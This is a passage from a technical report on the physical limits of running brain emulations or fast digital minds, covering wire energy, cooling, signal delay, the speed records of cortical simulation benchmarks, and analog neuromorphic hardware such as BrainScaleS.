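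Byrnes instead attributed the energy that chips lose in their wires to the voltage their transistors need. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would stand out from the noise in a wire. Chips use the transistor's voltage for both. Because the energy lost grows with the square of the voltage, the wires use about a million times more energy than they need to. Byrnes's formula for ordinary wires gives a result close to Cannell's, which Byrnes considers a coincidence.

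To recover that factor of a million, engineers would need either billions of microscopic voltage converters, one for each transistor, or a new kind of switch that works at about a millivolt. Byrnes lists several candidates. One is a tiny mechanical arm that carries hundreds of electron charges, so that even a low voltage moves it firmly. Another would stack two blocks of a material that turns voltage into pressure and back, but the IBM group that worked on it seems to have given up. Byrnes thinks at least some of these approaches are sound in principle, but he doesn't expect them to reach commercial chips soon.

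An entrant called spxtr calculated the maximum data rate of 100 metres of standard coaxial cable carrying a 1-watt signal at 5 GHz. More than 90% of the power would turn into heat along the way, but the cable could carry 160 billion bits per second, so the loss would be only about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. This is 200 times less than the lower of Cannell's two figures. Cannell replied that his limit applied only to wires at the smallest scale, where designers trade energy for space, and said he regretted calling it fundamental. The cable is about an inch thick, so it would be no use inside a chip, but a machine could use it to send data across a room with much less energy than Cannell's rule implies.

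Light and superconductors could also carry signals with very little loss. But the light used in optical links has a wavelength about 1,000 times the size of Cannell's tiles, so optical parts are too bulky to replace most of the short wires on a chip. DaemonicSigil was more optimistic about superconductors, since some already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, 77 kelvins. Cooling reduces the benefit, because pumping one joule of heat from 77 kelvins to room temperature takes at least 2.9 joules of work. Byrnes agreed with Cannell that neither technology was likely to cut the energy lost in a chip's wiring by orders of magnitude.

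Cannell eventually conceded that he should speak of limits on conventional computation. With that qualification, his estimate of ten megawatts is reasonable for a mind running a million times faster than a human brain on hardware that engineers know how to make. But his physical argument for the estimate doesn't hold up, and no law of physics requires that much power.

### How the contest was judged

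Much of this argument took place in a contest that Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel announced in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*. Cannell's analysis had impressed him, but he couldn't assess it himself and wondered why so few people had discussed it. He offered to reward entries that examined the technical claims seriously and advanced the debate, whichever side they took. At that stage he found DaemonicSigil's post unconvincing because it relied on exotic hardware that Cannell had explicitly excluded.

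The contest drew more than 100 technical comments. In July 2023, Gietelink Oldenziel named DaemonicSigil, spxtr, Byrnes and Ege Erdil as the winners in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*. Erdil, a co-author of the chip efficiency study, had been the first to suggest testing Cannell's limit on a cable. Each winner received $150, and Cannell paid part of the money. Gietelink Oldenziel had once given a talk on Cannell's views, but by the end he was "much more skeptical" and thought the tile model was probably invalid. He still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs important. He described himself as a layman, so his verdict is weaker evidence than the calculations.

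### Removing ten megawatts

An H100 gives off about 700 watts, or roughly 90 watts per square centimetre. At a round 100 watts per square centimetre, dissipating 10 megawatts would take 10 square metres of cooled surface. To carry that heat away, water that warms by 40 degrees would have to flow at about 60 litres per second.

Laboratories have removed heat much faster. In *High-Performance Heat Sinking for VLSI* (1981), Tuckerman and Pease etched narrow channels into the back of a piece of silicon, pumped water through them and removed 790 watts per square centimetre. In *Co-designing electronics with microfluidics for more sustainable cooling* (2020), van Erp, Soleimanzadeh and colleagues built the channels into the same chip as the electronics. They reported removing more than 1,700 watts per square centimetre, with pumps that used less than a thousandth of that power. At this rate, removing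 10 megawatts would take about 0.6 square metres of chip.

The highest cooling rates have been reached in experiments with water-cooled metal tubes, and no working chip has come close to them. Mudawar and Bowers (1999) forced cold water through short, narrow tubes at very high speed and removed up to 27,600 watts per square centimetre before the cooling failed. That is more than the roughly 21,000 watts per square centimetre that a one-litre sphere producing 10 megawatts would have to shed from its outer surface.

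Chipmakers have begun to adopt the milder versions. In September 2025 Microsoft reported tests of channels etched into the back of the silicon, which removed heat up to three times better than the cold plates that data centres now attach to their chips. At best, this would reduce the 10 square metres to a little over 3.

Electricity would cost little per thought. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running the brain at 10 megawatts would cost $1,000 an hour. It would do a million hours of thinking in that time, so each subjective hour would cost a tenth of a cent. Cannell wrote in the contest thread that faster thought is the whole advantage of AI on silicon, even though it takes enormous amounts of energy. The total supply of power is a tighter limit than its price. Cannell put the world's power production at just under 5 terawatts, enough for at most 500,000 minds at 10 megawatts each.

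### Heat against signal delay

A machine that spreads out to stay cool has longer wires, so signals take longer to cross it. If the machine is a square with an area of 10 square metres, each side is 3.2 metres long, and a signal at half the speed of light crosses it in about 21 nanoseconds. At a millionfold speedup, that is about 21 milliseconds of the mind's own time.

Signals in the brain are delayed too, taking 1.5 milliseconds to travel 15 centimetres at 100 metres per second and 150 milliseconds at 1 metre per second. In a brain sped up a million times, these delays would be 1.5 and 150 nanoseconds. The machine's delay of 21 nanoseconds falls between them, so its signals would travel more slowly than those in the sped-up brain's fastest long fibres but faster than those in many of the thin ones.

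The delay gets worse quickly at higher speeds. Let *P* be the mind's power at speed 1, *s* the speedup, *q* the heat that cooling can remove per unit area and *v* the speed of signals. A flat square machine needs an area of *Ps*/*q*, so a signal takes √(*Ps*/*q*) / *v* to cross it. Measured in the mind's own time, the delay is *s* times as long:

*s*^(3/2) × √(*P*/*q*) / *v*.

A mind that runs ten times faster therefore has about 32 times the delay in its own time. With a *P* of 10 watts and cooling at 100 watts per square centimetre, the results are:

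| Speedup | Power | Side of square | Crossing time | Crossing time in the mind's own time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 kW | 10 cm | 0.7 ns | 0.0007 ms |
| 100,000 | 1 MW | 1 m | 6.7 ns | 0.7 ms |
| 1,000,000 | 10 MW | 3.2 m | 21 ns | 21 ms |
| 10,000,000 | 100 MW | 10 m | 67 ns | 670 ms |

The delay in sending a message across the machine is negligible at a speedup of 1,000, but at ten million it lasts longer, in the mind's subjective time, than a person takes to name a picture.

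An emulation can't be sped up as much as these numbers suggest, because it can delay a signal that arrives too early but can't compensate for one that arrives late. If the brain's thick fibres carry signals 15 centimetres in 5 milliseconds, a flat machine can match them only up to a speedup of about 380,000. An artificial mind designed to send fewer urgent messages over long distances could run faster.

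The machine's 10 square metres of surface could be split into a stack of 32 boards, each 56 centimetres square and about 2 centimetres apart, instead of laid flat. A signal could cross that stack in about 4 nanoseconds, which would allow an emulation to run slightly more than a million times faster than a person. Drexler's mug is much more compact, with water flowing through the whole block. A signal would cross it in under a nanosecond, but the block would have to shed about 50 kilowatts of heat from every cubic centimetre.

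Better cooling raises the top speed of a flat machine only slowly. For a given delay in the mind's own time, the speed is proportional to the cube root of *q*/*P*, so cooling at 1,700 watts per square centimetre instead of 100 lets a mind run only about 2.6 times faster. Hardware that used a thousandth of the energy per operation would allow a tenfold increase.

These times assume a straight run of good cable. In a real computer, a message between chips also passes through switches, and each one in a data centre typically adds 100 nanoseconds or more. At a millionfold speedup, that is at least a tenth of a second of the mind's own time per switch, about five times the delay from 3.2 metres of cable, so the mind would need direct links between its parts.

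## A square millimetre of cortex simulated faster than life

Since 2018, several groups have competed to simulate the same small piece of brain as fast as possible on digital computers. The record is 22.7 times faster than real time. Nobody has built a machine that could run a whole brain at a million times its normal speed.

### The benchmark

Potjans and Diesmann published the model in 2014. It represents the neurons under one square millimetre of cortex. *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* (2024) gives its size as 77,169 neurons and around 300 million synapses. The neurons lie in four layers, each containing excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, and inhibitory neurons, which make them less likely to fire. The connections are random, but their probabilities come from experiments on rats and cats.

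Every neuron follows the leaky integrate-and-fire model, which is among the simplest that produce spikes, according to *Fast simulations of highly-connected spiking cortical models using GPUs* (2020). Incoming spikes raise or lower the neuron's voltage, which drifts back towards its resting level between spikes. If the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets.

The simulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so one simulated second takes 10,000 steps. Each step depends on the result of the one before, so the steps must run one after another. The simulation's serial depth is much greater than the brain's, because it takes 50 steps to cover the 5 milliseconds that Feldman allowed for one step of neural processing.

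At first, a simulated second took several minutes to compute (Senk, Kurth et al., *Constructive community race*, 2025). The model became the standard test of speed partly because it is small enough to run on modest hardware but has as many connections per neuron as real cortex. Larger networks are easier to simulate for their size because each neuron connects directly to a smaller share of the others (Kurth, Senk et al., *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, 2021).

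A fast result counts only if the simulated activity is accurate. To check this, researchers compare the neurons' firing rates, the irregularity of their spikes and the correlations between neurons with those in a reference simulation. These checks are statistical, so a program can pass them without reproducing any particular animal's cortex.

### Four phases in every step

The model's neurons are divided among many processor cores. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, describe the four phases of each cycle:

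- **Update:** each core works out the new voltages of its own neurons and notes which of them fire.
- **Collocate:** the cores gather the new spikes into compact lists.
- **Communicate:** the cores exchange these lists.
- **Deliver:** each core looks up the synapses that every incoming spike must cross, and adds their strengths to the future input of the receiving neurons.

The shortest connection delay in the model is 0.1 milliseconds, the length of one step, so the cores have to exchange spikes after every step. If the shortest delay were 1 millisecond, they could run ten steps between exchanges.

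### The speed records

In 2018 the fastest simulation still took almost two seconds of computing per simulated second. SpiNNaker, a University of Manchester machine with thousands of low-power cores, initially ran the model at a twentieth of real-time speed. Its designers had planned for steps of 1 millisecond, but the model used steps of 0.1 milliseconds. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) reported that SpiNNaker reached real time after programmers changed how it divided the work of simulating synapses.

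The table shows some of the main results since then. A synaptic event is the delivery of one spike across one synapse, and a nanojoule (nJ) is a billionth of a joule. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after it leaves the factory.

| Year | Hardware | Speedup | Energy per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | SpiNNaker | 1.0 | 601 nJ |
| 2021 | Two computers with conventional processors | 1.9 | 480 nJ |
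| 2022 | IBM machine with 345 FPGA nodes | 4.0 | 284 nJ |
| 2023 | One graphics chip | 3.7 | 74 nJ |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, a cluster of 35 FPGA boards | 20 | 48 nJ |
| 2026 | Four Graphcore processors | 22.7 | 13 nJ |

Schöfmann and colleagues set the latest record in 2026 with processors that Graphcore designed for AI. The energy figures aren't strictly comparable, because the Graphcore figure covers only the processors, while the neuroAIx figure includes external memory and other parts on the boards.

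### Why memory and communication set the pace

At 22.7 times life speed, each simulated 0.1-millisecond step takes 100 / 22.7 = 4.4 microseconds to compute, or about 8,100 clock cycles on the 1.85 GHz processors.

The arithmetic in a step should take only a small part of this time. The four processors have 5,888 cores, so each core handles about 13 neurons. Neurons in the model fire 3.2 times a second on average, so only about 25 of the 77,169 fire in any one step. Each spike crosses about 3,880 synapses, making roughly 96,000 synaptic events, or 16 per core. Updating 13 simple neurons and adding 16 numbers should take a core a few hundred cycles at most.

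The processor spends most of its time finding data, moving it and waiting for it. A conventional processor keeps most data in separate memory chips and copies what it needs into a small, fast store called a cache. This works well when a program uses the same data repeatedly or reads it in order. But the data for a spike's synapses can be scattered across memory, so the processor often has to wait for it.

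Kurth and colleagues saw this happen on a computer with 128 cores. They first spread the work so that no two active cores shared a cache. Adding a 33rd core forced two cores to share, and the simulation suddenly slowed down. The computer drew less power with all 128 cores active than with 64 widely spaced ones, probably because the cores spent more time waiting.

Graphcore's processors avoid much of this delay because every core has its own 624 kilobytes of fast memory, which it can read in six cycles. To make the most of this memory, Schöfmann and colleagues divided the neurons into groups and gave each core only the synapses that run from one group to another, so a core needs to check spikes from only one group. Smaller groups mean fewer spikes to check, but they spread the work less evenly. The best arrangement had 16 groups of sending neurons. Even then, the busiest thread (one of six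 streams of instructions that a core runs in turn) had an estimated 18 synapses to process in a typical step, compared with an average of 2.7. All the other threads had to wait for it.

Doubling the processors from four to eight lengthened each step from 4.4 microseconds to at least 6.4, cutting the speedup to at most 15.6. Each core had fewer neurons to update, but updating was already the quickest phase, and the cores now had to exchange spikes across twice as many processors. Under Amdahl's law, extra hardware eventually stops helping, but the law leaves out communication time, which can make extra hardware slow a simulation down. Language models run into a similar limit.

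Four processors were also the fewest that could hold the model in memory. The fastest arrangement was therefore the most compact one.

### What a hundredfold speedup would take

Neuroscientists want to run the model 100 times faster than life, mainly to study learning, which can take hours or days. A simulated day takes just over an hour at the current record and would take 14 minutes at 100 times life speed. Senk and colleagues note that running many simulations at once is often no substitute for running one faster, because researchers need the result of one experiment to plan the next.

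A hundredfold speedup leaves 1 microsecond for each step. All four phases would have to fit into 1,850 cycles of a Graphcore processor. Senk and colleagues give the delays that stand in the way on other hardware:

- A message takes about 0.5 microseconds to pass between computers over a modern high-speed network, and 5 microseconds over an older one.
- A graphics chip takes at least 2.5 microseconds to start each new piece of work. One leading program starts four per step, which takes 10 microseconds and limits it to about ten times life speed.

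These delays come from the design of the equipment, not from the speed of light. In 4.4 microseconds, a signal at half the speed of light travels 660 metres, much farther than the distance between four processors in one machine. Better-designed links could therefore save a lot of time.

Senk and colleagues think a 100-fold speedup is achievable on specialised hardware. Among conventional chips, they found that computing time fell roughly with the square of the nominal feature size. If FPGAs follow the same rule, raising neuroAIx's 20-fold speedup to 100-fold would mean making its chips' features about 2.2 times smaller, from 28 nanometres to 12 or 13. Graphics chips passed that point years ago. But this assumes that communication, the hardest part to speed up, improves as much as everything else.

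This kind of simulation could not run a million times faster than life. Each step would have to finish in 0.1 nanoseconds, but a single clock cycle at 5.5 GHz takes 0.18. Even a machine that completed all four phases in one cycle could run only 550,000 times faster than life. Going faster would require longer steps or a different method, such as that of analog machines like BrainScaleS, which have a physical circuit for each neuron.

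### What extra speed costs in energy

Faster simulations have generally used less energy per synaptic event because they ran on newer hardware. On the same hardware, the energy per event depends on how the simulation gains its extra speed.

Kurth and colleagues found that the simulation ran faster and used less energy on all 128 cores of a computer than on 64. The computer drew 200 watts even when idle, so finishing sooner saved energy. Adding a second computer made the simulation about 26% faster but raised the energy per synaptic event by 45%. In the 2018 tests, going from 3 computers to 12 made the simulation 1.9 times faster and multiplied the energy per event by 1.7.

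The energy a mind uses per subjective second is proportional to the energy per synaptic event, because the number of events in each second of its own time doesn't depend on its speed. On these machines, then, running faster took no more energy per subjective second, and sometimes less, until a computer was fully used. After that, each further gain in speed took much more energy. Going from four to eight Graphcore processors nearly tripled the processor time needed for each simulated second, with no gain in speed.

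### The power a whole brain would need

A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a post on the forum LessWrong. If each carries 1 to 5 spikes a second, the total is between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second. At the Graphcore processors' 13 nanojoules per event, the power needed at ordinary human speed would be:

10¹⁴ × 13 × 10⁻⁹ = 1.3 million watts

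10¹⁵ × 13 × 10⁻⁹ = 13 million watts

This is 65,000 to 650,000 times the brain's 20 watts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $130 to $1,300 per subjective hour. The low end of Carlsmith's estimate of synaptic activity, 10¹³ events per second, would reduce the power to 130 kilowatts.

If the energy per event stayed the same, a millionfold speedup would take 1.3 to 13 terawatts. Cannell's hypothetical machine would use 10 megawatts, and the whole world produces just under 5 terawatts of power. Senk and colleagues put the energy of a synaptic event in the brain at 19 to 760 femtojoules. The Graphcore processors use about 17,000 to 700,000 times as much.

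### What the benchmark leaves out

The calculation assumes that the benchmark's simple neuron model would be enough for a whole brain. Real neurons have branching dendrites that process signals before they reach the cell body, so an emulation might need to simulate many parts of each cell.

The benchmark also excludes learning, so its synapses keep the same strengths throughout. Senk and colleagues report that giving all connections of the same type their average strength hardly affects the measured statistics. This lets some programs save a lot of memory by regenerating connections when they need them instead of storing them. A mind that learned would have to store each synapse's strength separately and keep updating it, adding to the memory traffic that already slows these simulations.

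Finally, at four Graphcore processors for every 300 million synapses, simulating a whole brain's 170 trillion synapses would take about 2.3 million processors. The machine would have more time to deliver spikes between distant regions than local ones. A spike that takes 5 milliseconds to reach another part of the brain isn't due for 50 steps, so at 22.7 times life speed the machine would have about 220 microseconds to deliver it. But it would still have to synchronise millions of processors, and existing programs struggle with far fewer. One model links 32 areas of the macaque monkey's visual system, each based on the benchmark, and Senk and colleagues say it runs far slower than real time.

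### The largest simulations

In November 2025, a Japanese and American team announced a simulation of an entire mouse cortex on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The model had almost 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). Fugaku has 158,976 nodes, each a small computer. GeekWire reported that the full-scale run used the whole machine and took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity.

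That is about 700 times slower than the benchmark record, even though each node had only about 60 neurons to simulate. Much of the difference arises because the team divided each neuron into hundreds of compartments and calculated how they affected one another. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who co-led the project, told GeekWire that such simulations often run thousands of times slower than real time. Despite this detail, the simulation left out learning and neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole groups of neurons.

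Arkhipov expects that a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, would fit on Fugaku, though this claim concerns capacity, not speed. The human cortex alone has about 21 billion neurons, so simulating it in the same detail and at the same 32-fold slowdown would take about 2,100 machines like Fugaku.

A team at Fudan University in Shanghai took the opposite approach, simulating as many neurons as a human brain has but in little detail. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran on 14,012 graphics chips, according to *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022). Simulating one second took 65 seconds when the neurons fired 7 times a second on average, and 119 seconds at 30 times a second.

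The Fudan model is the size of a human brain, but it isn't an emulation of one. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, notes that it has only about 600 synapses per neuron, a fifth to a tenth as many as a real brain. The team estimated the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show individual cells.

The table compares these two simulations with three earlier ones that Lu and colleagues list. The K computer was Fugaku's predecessor.

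| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Computing time per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat-sized cerebellum | 1 billion | not given | 0.8 seconds |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | about 10 million | 26 billion | up to 32 seconds |
| Human-sized brain at Fudan | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65 to 119 seconds |
| Large network on the K computer | 6 billion | 24.5 trillion | 322 seconds |
| Smaller network on the K computer | 1.9 billion | 11.1 trillion | 2,481 seconds |

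Size alone doesn't determine speed. The cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, has a regular, repeating structure and relatively few synapses per neuron. Its simulation also used 1-millisecond steps and ran slightly faster than life with a hundred times as many neurons as the mouse cortex. Lu and colleagues found that memory access and communication limited their own simulation, as they do the benchmark. Irregular wiring made this worse, because some chips had to send far more spikes than others.

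### Hardware for a human emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates the hardware needed to emulate a human brain in real time. Its more detailed scenario gives each neuron five compartments and lets synapses strengthen or weaken briefly after use. The scenario excludes the lasting changes that would let the emulation form new memories.

According to the website for Zanichelli and colleagues' report *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, emulating a human brain would take about 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and 1 to 3 petabytes (1 to 3 million gigabytes) of memory. This is 10,000 times the 10¹⁵ FLOP per second that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match the brain's abilities. Emulating a mouse brain would take about a thousandth of the computation and memory needed for the human emulation. The supercomputer El Capitan already has enough fast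 memory, 5.4 petabytes, to store the human emulation.

Moving the data is harder than storing it. The LessWrong post works out how many H100 chips a real-time emulation would need if it updated every synapse at every step:

- 34,000 to store the synapses and neurons
- 209,000 to do the arithmetic
- about 9 million to read the synapses from memory fast enough

Nearly all of that reading would be wasted, because most synapses carry only a few spikes in the 10,000 steps that make up each simulated second. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. The post estimates that with this method and less precise numbers, 10,000 to 40,000 H100s would be enough, even with learning included. The limit would then be the memory needed to hold the synapses. The lower part of the range assumes that the emulation could drop its weakest synapses, which nobody has tested in a detailed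 brain model. The AI model Claude wrote most of the appendix containing these calculations, though the main figures follow from the stated assumptions.

At the central estimate of 20,000 chips and 700 watts each, the emulation would draw 14 megawatts, close to the top of the range calculated from the benchmark.

The emulation needs so many chips for storage that it can run somewhat faster than a person without adding more. Each chip would take about 11 microseconds to update its 4.3 million neurons. At ordinary speed, a step lasts 100 microseconds, so the chips would be idle most of the time. At five times that speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 for communication and synapses. At ten times, a step lasts 10 microseconds, less than the neuron updates alone would take. The post therefore puts the top speed at about five times a person's. At a rental price of $2 per chip per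 hour, the emulation costs $40,000 an hour at any speed, so a subjective hour costs $40,000 at ordinary speed and $8,000 at five times that speed.

More chips could raise the limit, but only if they could communicate fast enough. With 100,000 chips, updating the neurons would take about 2.2 microseconds. At 20 times a person's speed, each step would last 5 microseconds, leaving 2.8 for everything else, including exchanging and delivering a whole brain's spikes. The record simulation takes 4.4 microseconds per step with just four processors and a square millimetre of cortex. If the chips could finish each step in time, a subjective hour would cost $10,000, only a quarter more than at 5 times a person's speed.

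Computing power is also improving much faster than communication. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, while the rate at which chips read memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over ten years, those rates would make processors about 240 times faster, memory 10 times faster and links 5 times faster.

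## Analog and superconducting circuits that imitate neurons at high speed

An analog machine gives each neuron its own electrical circuit instead of repeatedly calculating its voltage, as a digital simulation does. The circuit's voltage rises, leaks away and triggers spikes as a living cell's does, but faster. Analog networks of up to a few thousand neurons have run 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than biological ones. Nobody has yet shown that the wiring in a much larger network could keep up with such speeds.

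### How a circuit can behave like a neuron

A neuron's membrane stores electric charge, as a capacitor does, and the charge leaks out through channels in the membrane. Göltz, Kriener and colleagues (2019), in *Fast and energy-efficient neuromorphic deep learning with first-spike times*, write the leaky integrate-and-fire model, which the cortical benchmark also uses, as an equation of this form for the voltage *u*:

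*C* d*u*/d*t* = *g*(*E* − *u*) + *I*,

where *C* is the capacitance, *g* is the conductance of the leak (how easily charge escapes), *E* is the resting voltage and *I* is the current arriving from synapses. If no current arrives, *u* drifts back towards *E*, covering about 63% of the distance in a time

τ = *C*/*g*.

This is the membrane time constant, and it sets the pace of the neuron.

A capacitor with a leak follows the equation without any calculation, whereas a digital computer has to solve it in small steps. *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) calls the analog approach "physical modeling". The designer can also choose *C* and *g*. If a living neuron has a capacitance of 200 picofarads and a leak of 10 nanosiemens, its τ is 20 milliseconds. A circuit with a hundredth of the capacitance and ten times the conductance has a τ of 20 microseconds. If the designer shortens the synapses'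 time constants and the recovery time after a spike by the same factor, the network goes through the same voltages in the same order, but 1,000 times faster.

A network of these circuits has no time steps, so clock cycles don't limit its speed the way they limit a digital simulation's. Its speed also doesn't depend on its size, because all the circuits work at once.

### BrainScaleS

Researchers at Heidelberg University and their partners have built two generations of a machine called BrainScaleS on this principle.

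| | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Manufacturing technology | 180 nanometres | 65 nanometres |
| Basic unit | Silicon wafer with 384 linked chips | Single chip |
| Neuron circuits | about 197,000 | 512 |
| Synapse circuits | about 44 million | 131,072 |

The longest run used first-generation hardware. In *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware*, Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues (2024) put a reduced version of the cortical benchmark on one wafer, with 7,712 neurons (a tenth of the full number) and 2.4 million synapses (under 1%). The network covered more than a year of biological time in 53 minutes. At the digital record of 22.7 times biological speed, a year takes 16 days.

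The wafer handled 162 billion synaptic events per second. If it drew its worst-case power of 2 kilowatts, it used about 12 nanojoules per event, slightly less than the 13 nanojoules used by the Graphcore processors that hold the digital record. The wafer's manufacturing technology dates from 1999, so newer analog chips could probably do better.

In short runs, the network ran at roughly biological speed overall. The wafer simulated 10 seconds of the network's time in a thousandth of a second, but changing the settings, starting the run and collecting the results took about 10 seconds.

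### Learning to read digits

Göltz and colleagues trained a BrainScaleS-2 chip to recognise handwritten digits. Each pixel of an image became a spike whose timing depended on the pixel's brightness. The spikes passed through a layer of 246 neurons to ten output neurons, one for each digit. The first output neuron to fire gave the chip's answer. Training adjusted the synapses so that the correct neuron fired well before the others.

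The BrainScaleS-2 chip drew 175 milliwatts and took 48 microseconds per image, so it used 8.4 microjoules per image. A graphics chip running a more elaborate network used about 850 microjoules per image. But Göltz and colleagues estimated that the graphics chip would use only about 10 microjoules or a little more on a network as simple as the one on BrainScaleS-2, so the saving may have been small. The graphics chip would also have averaged less than half a microsecond per image, presumably by working on many images at once, which is like running more copies of a mind rather than running one copy faster.

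The answer usually appeared within 6 to 9 microseconds. The chip spent most of the remaining time waiting for leftover voltages and currents to die away before the next image. *Surrogate gradients for analog neuromorphic computing* (2020) reports a similar experiment that cut the time to 11.8 microseconds per image, with 97.6% of answers correct. The chip's own processor reset the circuits between images.

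Exchanging data with the outside took about as long as the computation. The chip processed the 10,000 test images in 0.48 seconds, but 0.94 seconds passed between sending the images and receiving all the answers. An ordinary computer spent the other 0.46 seconds translating images into spikes, transferring data and decoding the results. This cut the effective speedup from 1,000 to about 510.

A fast network avoids this delay if its environment runs on the same chip. In *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* (Wunderlich, Kungl and colleagues, 2018), 32 neurons learned a simple version of the video game Pong while a small processor on the chip ran the game and adjusted the synapses. Fifty thousand rounds took about 25 seconds, or 7 hours of the network's own time, and used 1.4 joules at 57 milliwatts. An equivalent software simulation was at least ten times slower and used about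 a thousand times the energy.

### The cost in chips

A digital computer with enough memory can simulate a network of almost any size by running more slowly. On an analog chip, each neuron circuit imitates one neuron and can't take turns imitating others, so the whole network has to fit on the hardware at once.

Each neuron circuit on BrainScaleS-2 has 256 synapses, but a neuron in the cortical benchmark needs about 3,880. Joining 16 circuits into one neuron provides enough synapses but leaves room for only 32 neurons per chip, so the full benchmark would need about 2,400 chips. Schöfmann and colleagues also estimate over 2,000.

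By the same arithmetic, a human brain's 170 trillion synapses would take 1.3 billion chips. At 175 milliwatts each, they would draw about 230 megawatts. The mind would run 1,000 times faster than a person, so it would use 230 kilojoules per subjective second, about a sixth of the lowest estimate for Graphcore processors. These figures leave out the hardware that links the chips, which in the current multi-chip system uses more than ten times as much power as the chips do. Including it would raise the total above 2 gigawatts.

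### Wiring

Even on a single wafer, networks run out of wiring long before they run out of neuron circuits. *Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System* (Vogginger and Mayr, 2026) examines how many of a network's connections the first-generation machine can make. Each chip on the wafer has 224 inputs, and each input can carry spikes from about 59 neurons, so a chip can receive spikes from at most 224 × 59 = 13,216 neurons. The wafer has nearly 200,000 neuron circuits.

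In practice, the software that lays out networks on the wafer lost connections sooner. At 10,000 neurons, it lost more than 10% of the synapses when each neuron connected to 1% of the others, and more than 25% when each connected to 5%. This happened mainly because the wafer has only one in eight of the possible switches between the spike-carrying lines and the inputs. The tests used an early version of the layout software, and Vogginger and Mayr expect the newer version to do better.

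The second generation has not reached the size of a wafer. Its designers are linking separate chips instead, which the network's speed makes harder, because a delay of 1 microsecond between chips is 1 millisecond of the network's own time. A digital simulation can pause until a late spike arrives, but the analog circuits run continuously, so a late spike arrives at the wrong point in the network's activity.

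Ilmberger and Schemmel (2025), in *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system*, measured delays of 0.9 to 1.3 microseconds on a prototype with four chips, equivalent to 0.9 to 1.3 milliseconds in the network's own time. That would be fast enough for signals between distant brain regions, which take several milliseconds, but too slow for the shortest delay in the cortical benchmark, which is 0.1 milliseconds. The design should extend to at least 120 chips, with 61,000 neuron circuits and 15 million synapses, adding about 0.4 microseconds of delay.

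Direct links between chips would be much quicker. *A Unified Interconnection Network for Chiplet-Based Scaling of the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (Heinemann and Schemmel, 2026) presents a small routing chip that would sit beside each BrainScaleS-2 chip and pass spikes to neighbouring chips in a grid. In simulation, one hop takes as little as 16 nanoseconds. Crossing the benchmark's 2,400 chips from corner to corner would take about 100 hops, or 1.6 milliseconds of the network's own time. For a whole brain, the grid would be 36,000 chips wide, and crossing it would take more than a second of the mind's own time. A machine of that size would also need fast long-distance links and chips with far more synapses.

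### Uneven circuits and a nearly fixed speed

Analog circuits built to the same design differ slightly because manufacturing is imprecise. On the chip that learned Pong, the neurons' time constants varied widely until Wunderlich and colleagues tuned each neuron separately to within 5% of its target. Learning compensated for much of the remaining variation, but tied the network to particular circuits. When the researchers randomly reassigned the trained neurons to different circuits, the share of ball positions in which the network could catch the ball fell from 85% to 47%. Another 50,000 rounds of practice raised it to 81%.

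This would complicate copying a mind from one machine to another. A digital copy runs identically on any suitable computer, but an analog copy might behave differently until its owner tuned or retrained it. The circuits in that experiment had not been tuned individually, so careful tuning might prevent much of the loss.

The owner of an analog mind would also have little choice of speed. According to *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015), BrainScaleS combines small capacitors with large currents, so it cannot produce the long time constants that real-time interaction needs. A mind on this hardware could not slow down to talk to someone at human speed. Ilmberger and Schemmel note that users can lower the speedup within certain limits, for instance to reduce the effect of delays between chips. But this may save little energy, because Göltz and colleagues found that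 their chip drew the same power whether or not the network was active. A mind running at half speed could therefore use nearly twice the energy per subjective second.

### Superconducting neurons

Superconducting circuits can imitate neurons at far higher speeds. A superconductor carries current without resistance when it is cold enough. A Josephson junction is two superconductors separated by a thin insulating barrier. Current crosses the barrier without any voltage until it reaches a critical value, and then a voltage appears.

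Crotty, Schult and Segall (2010), in *Josephson junction simulation of neurons*, showed how to turn this threshold into a spike. The current *i* through a junction follows the equation

*i* = φ″ + Γφ′ + sin φ,

where φ is a quantum property of the junction called its phase, the dashes stand for rates of change and Γ measures damping. A pendulum pushed by a twisting force obeys the same equation, with φ as its angle. A gentle push only tilts the pendulum, but a strong enough one can send it over the top once before it settles again. In a junction, each such turn produces a brief voltage pulse of fixed size.

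The proposed neuron is a loop with two junctions. One junction starts the spike, as sodium channels do in a living cell, and the other ends it, as potassium channels do. In simulations, the circuit had a firing threshold and a recovery period, and its spikes lasted about 50 picoseconds.

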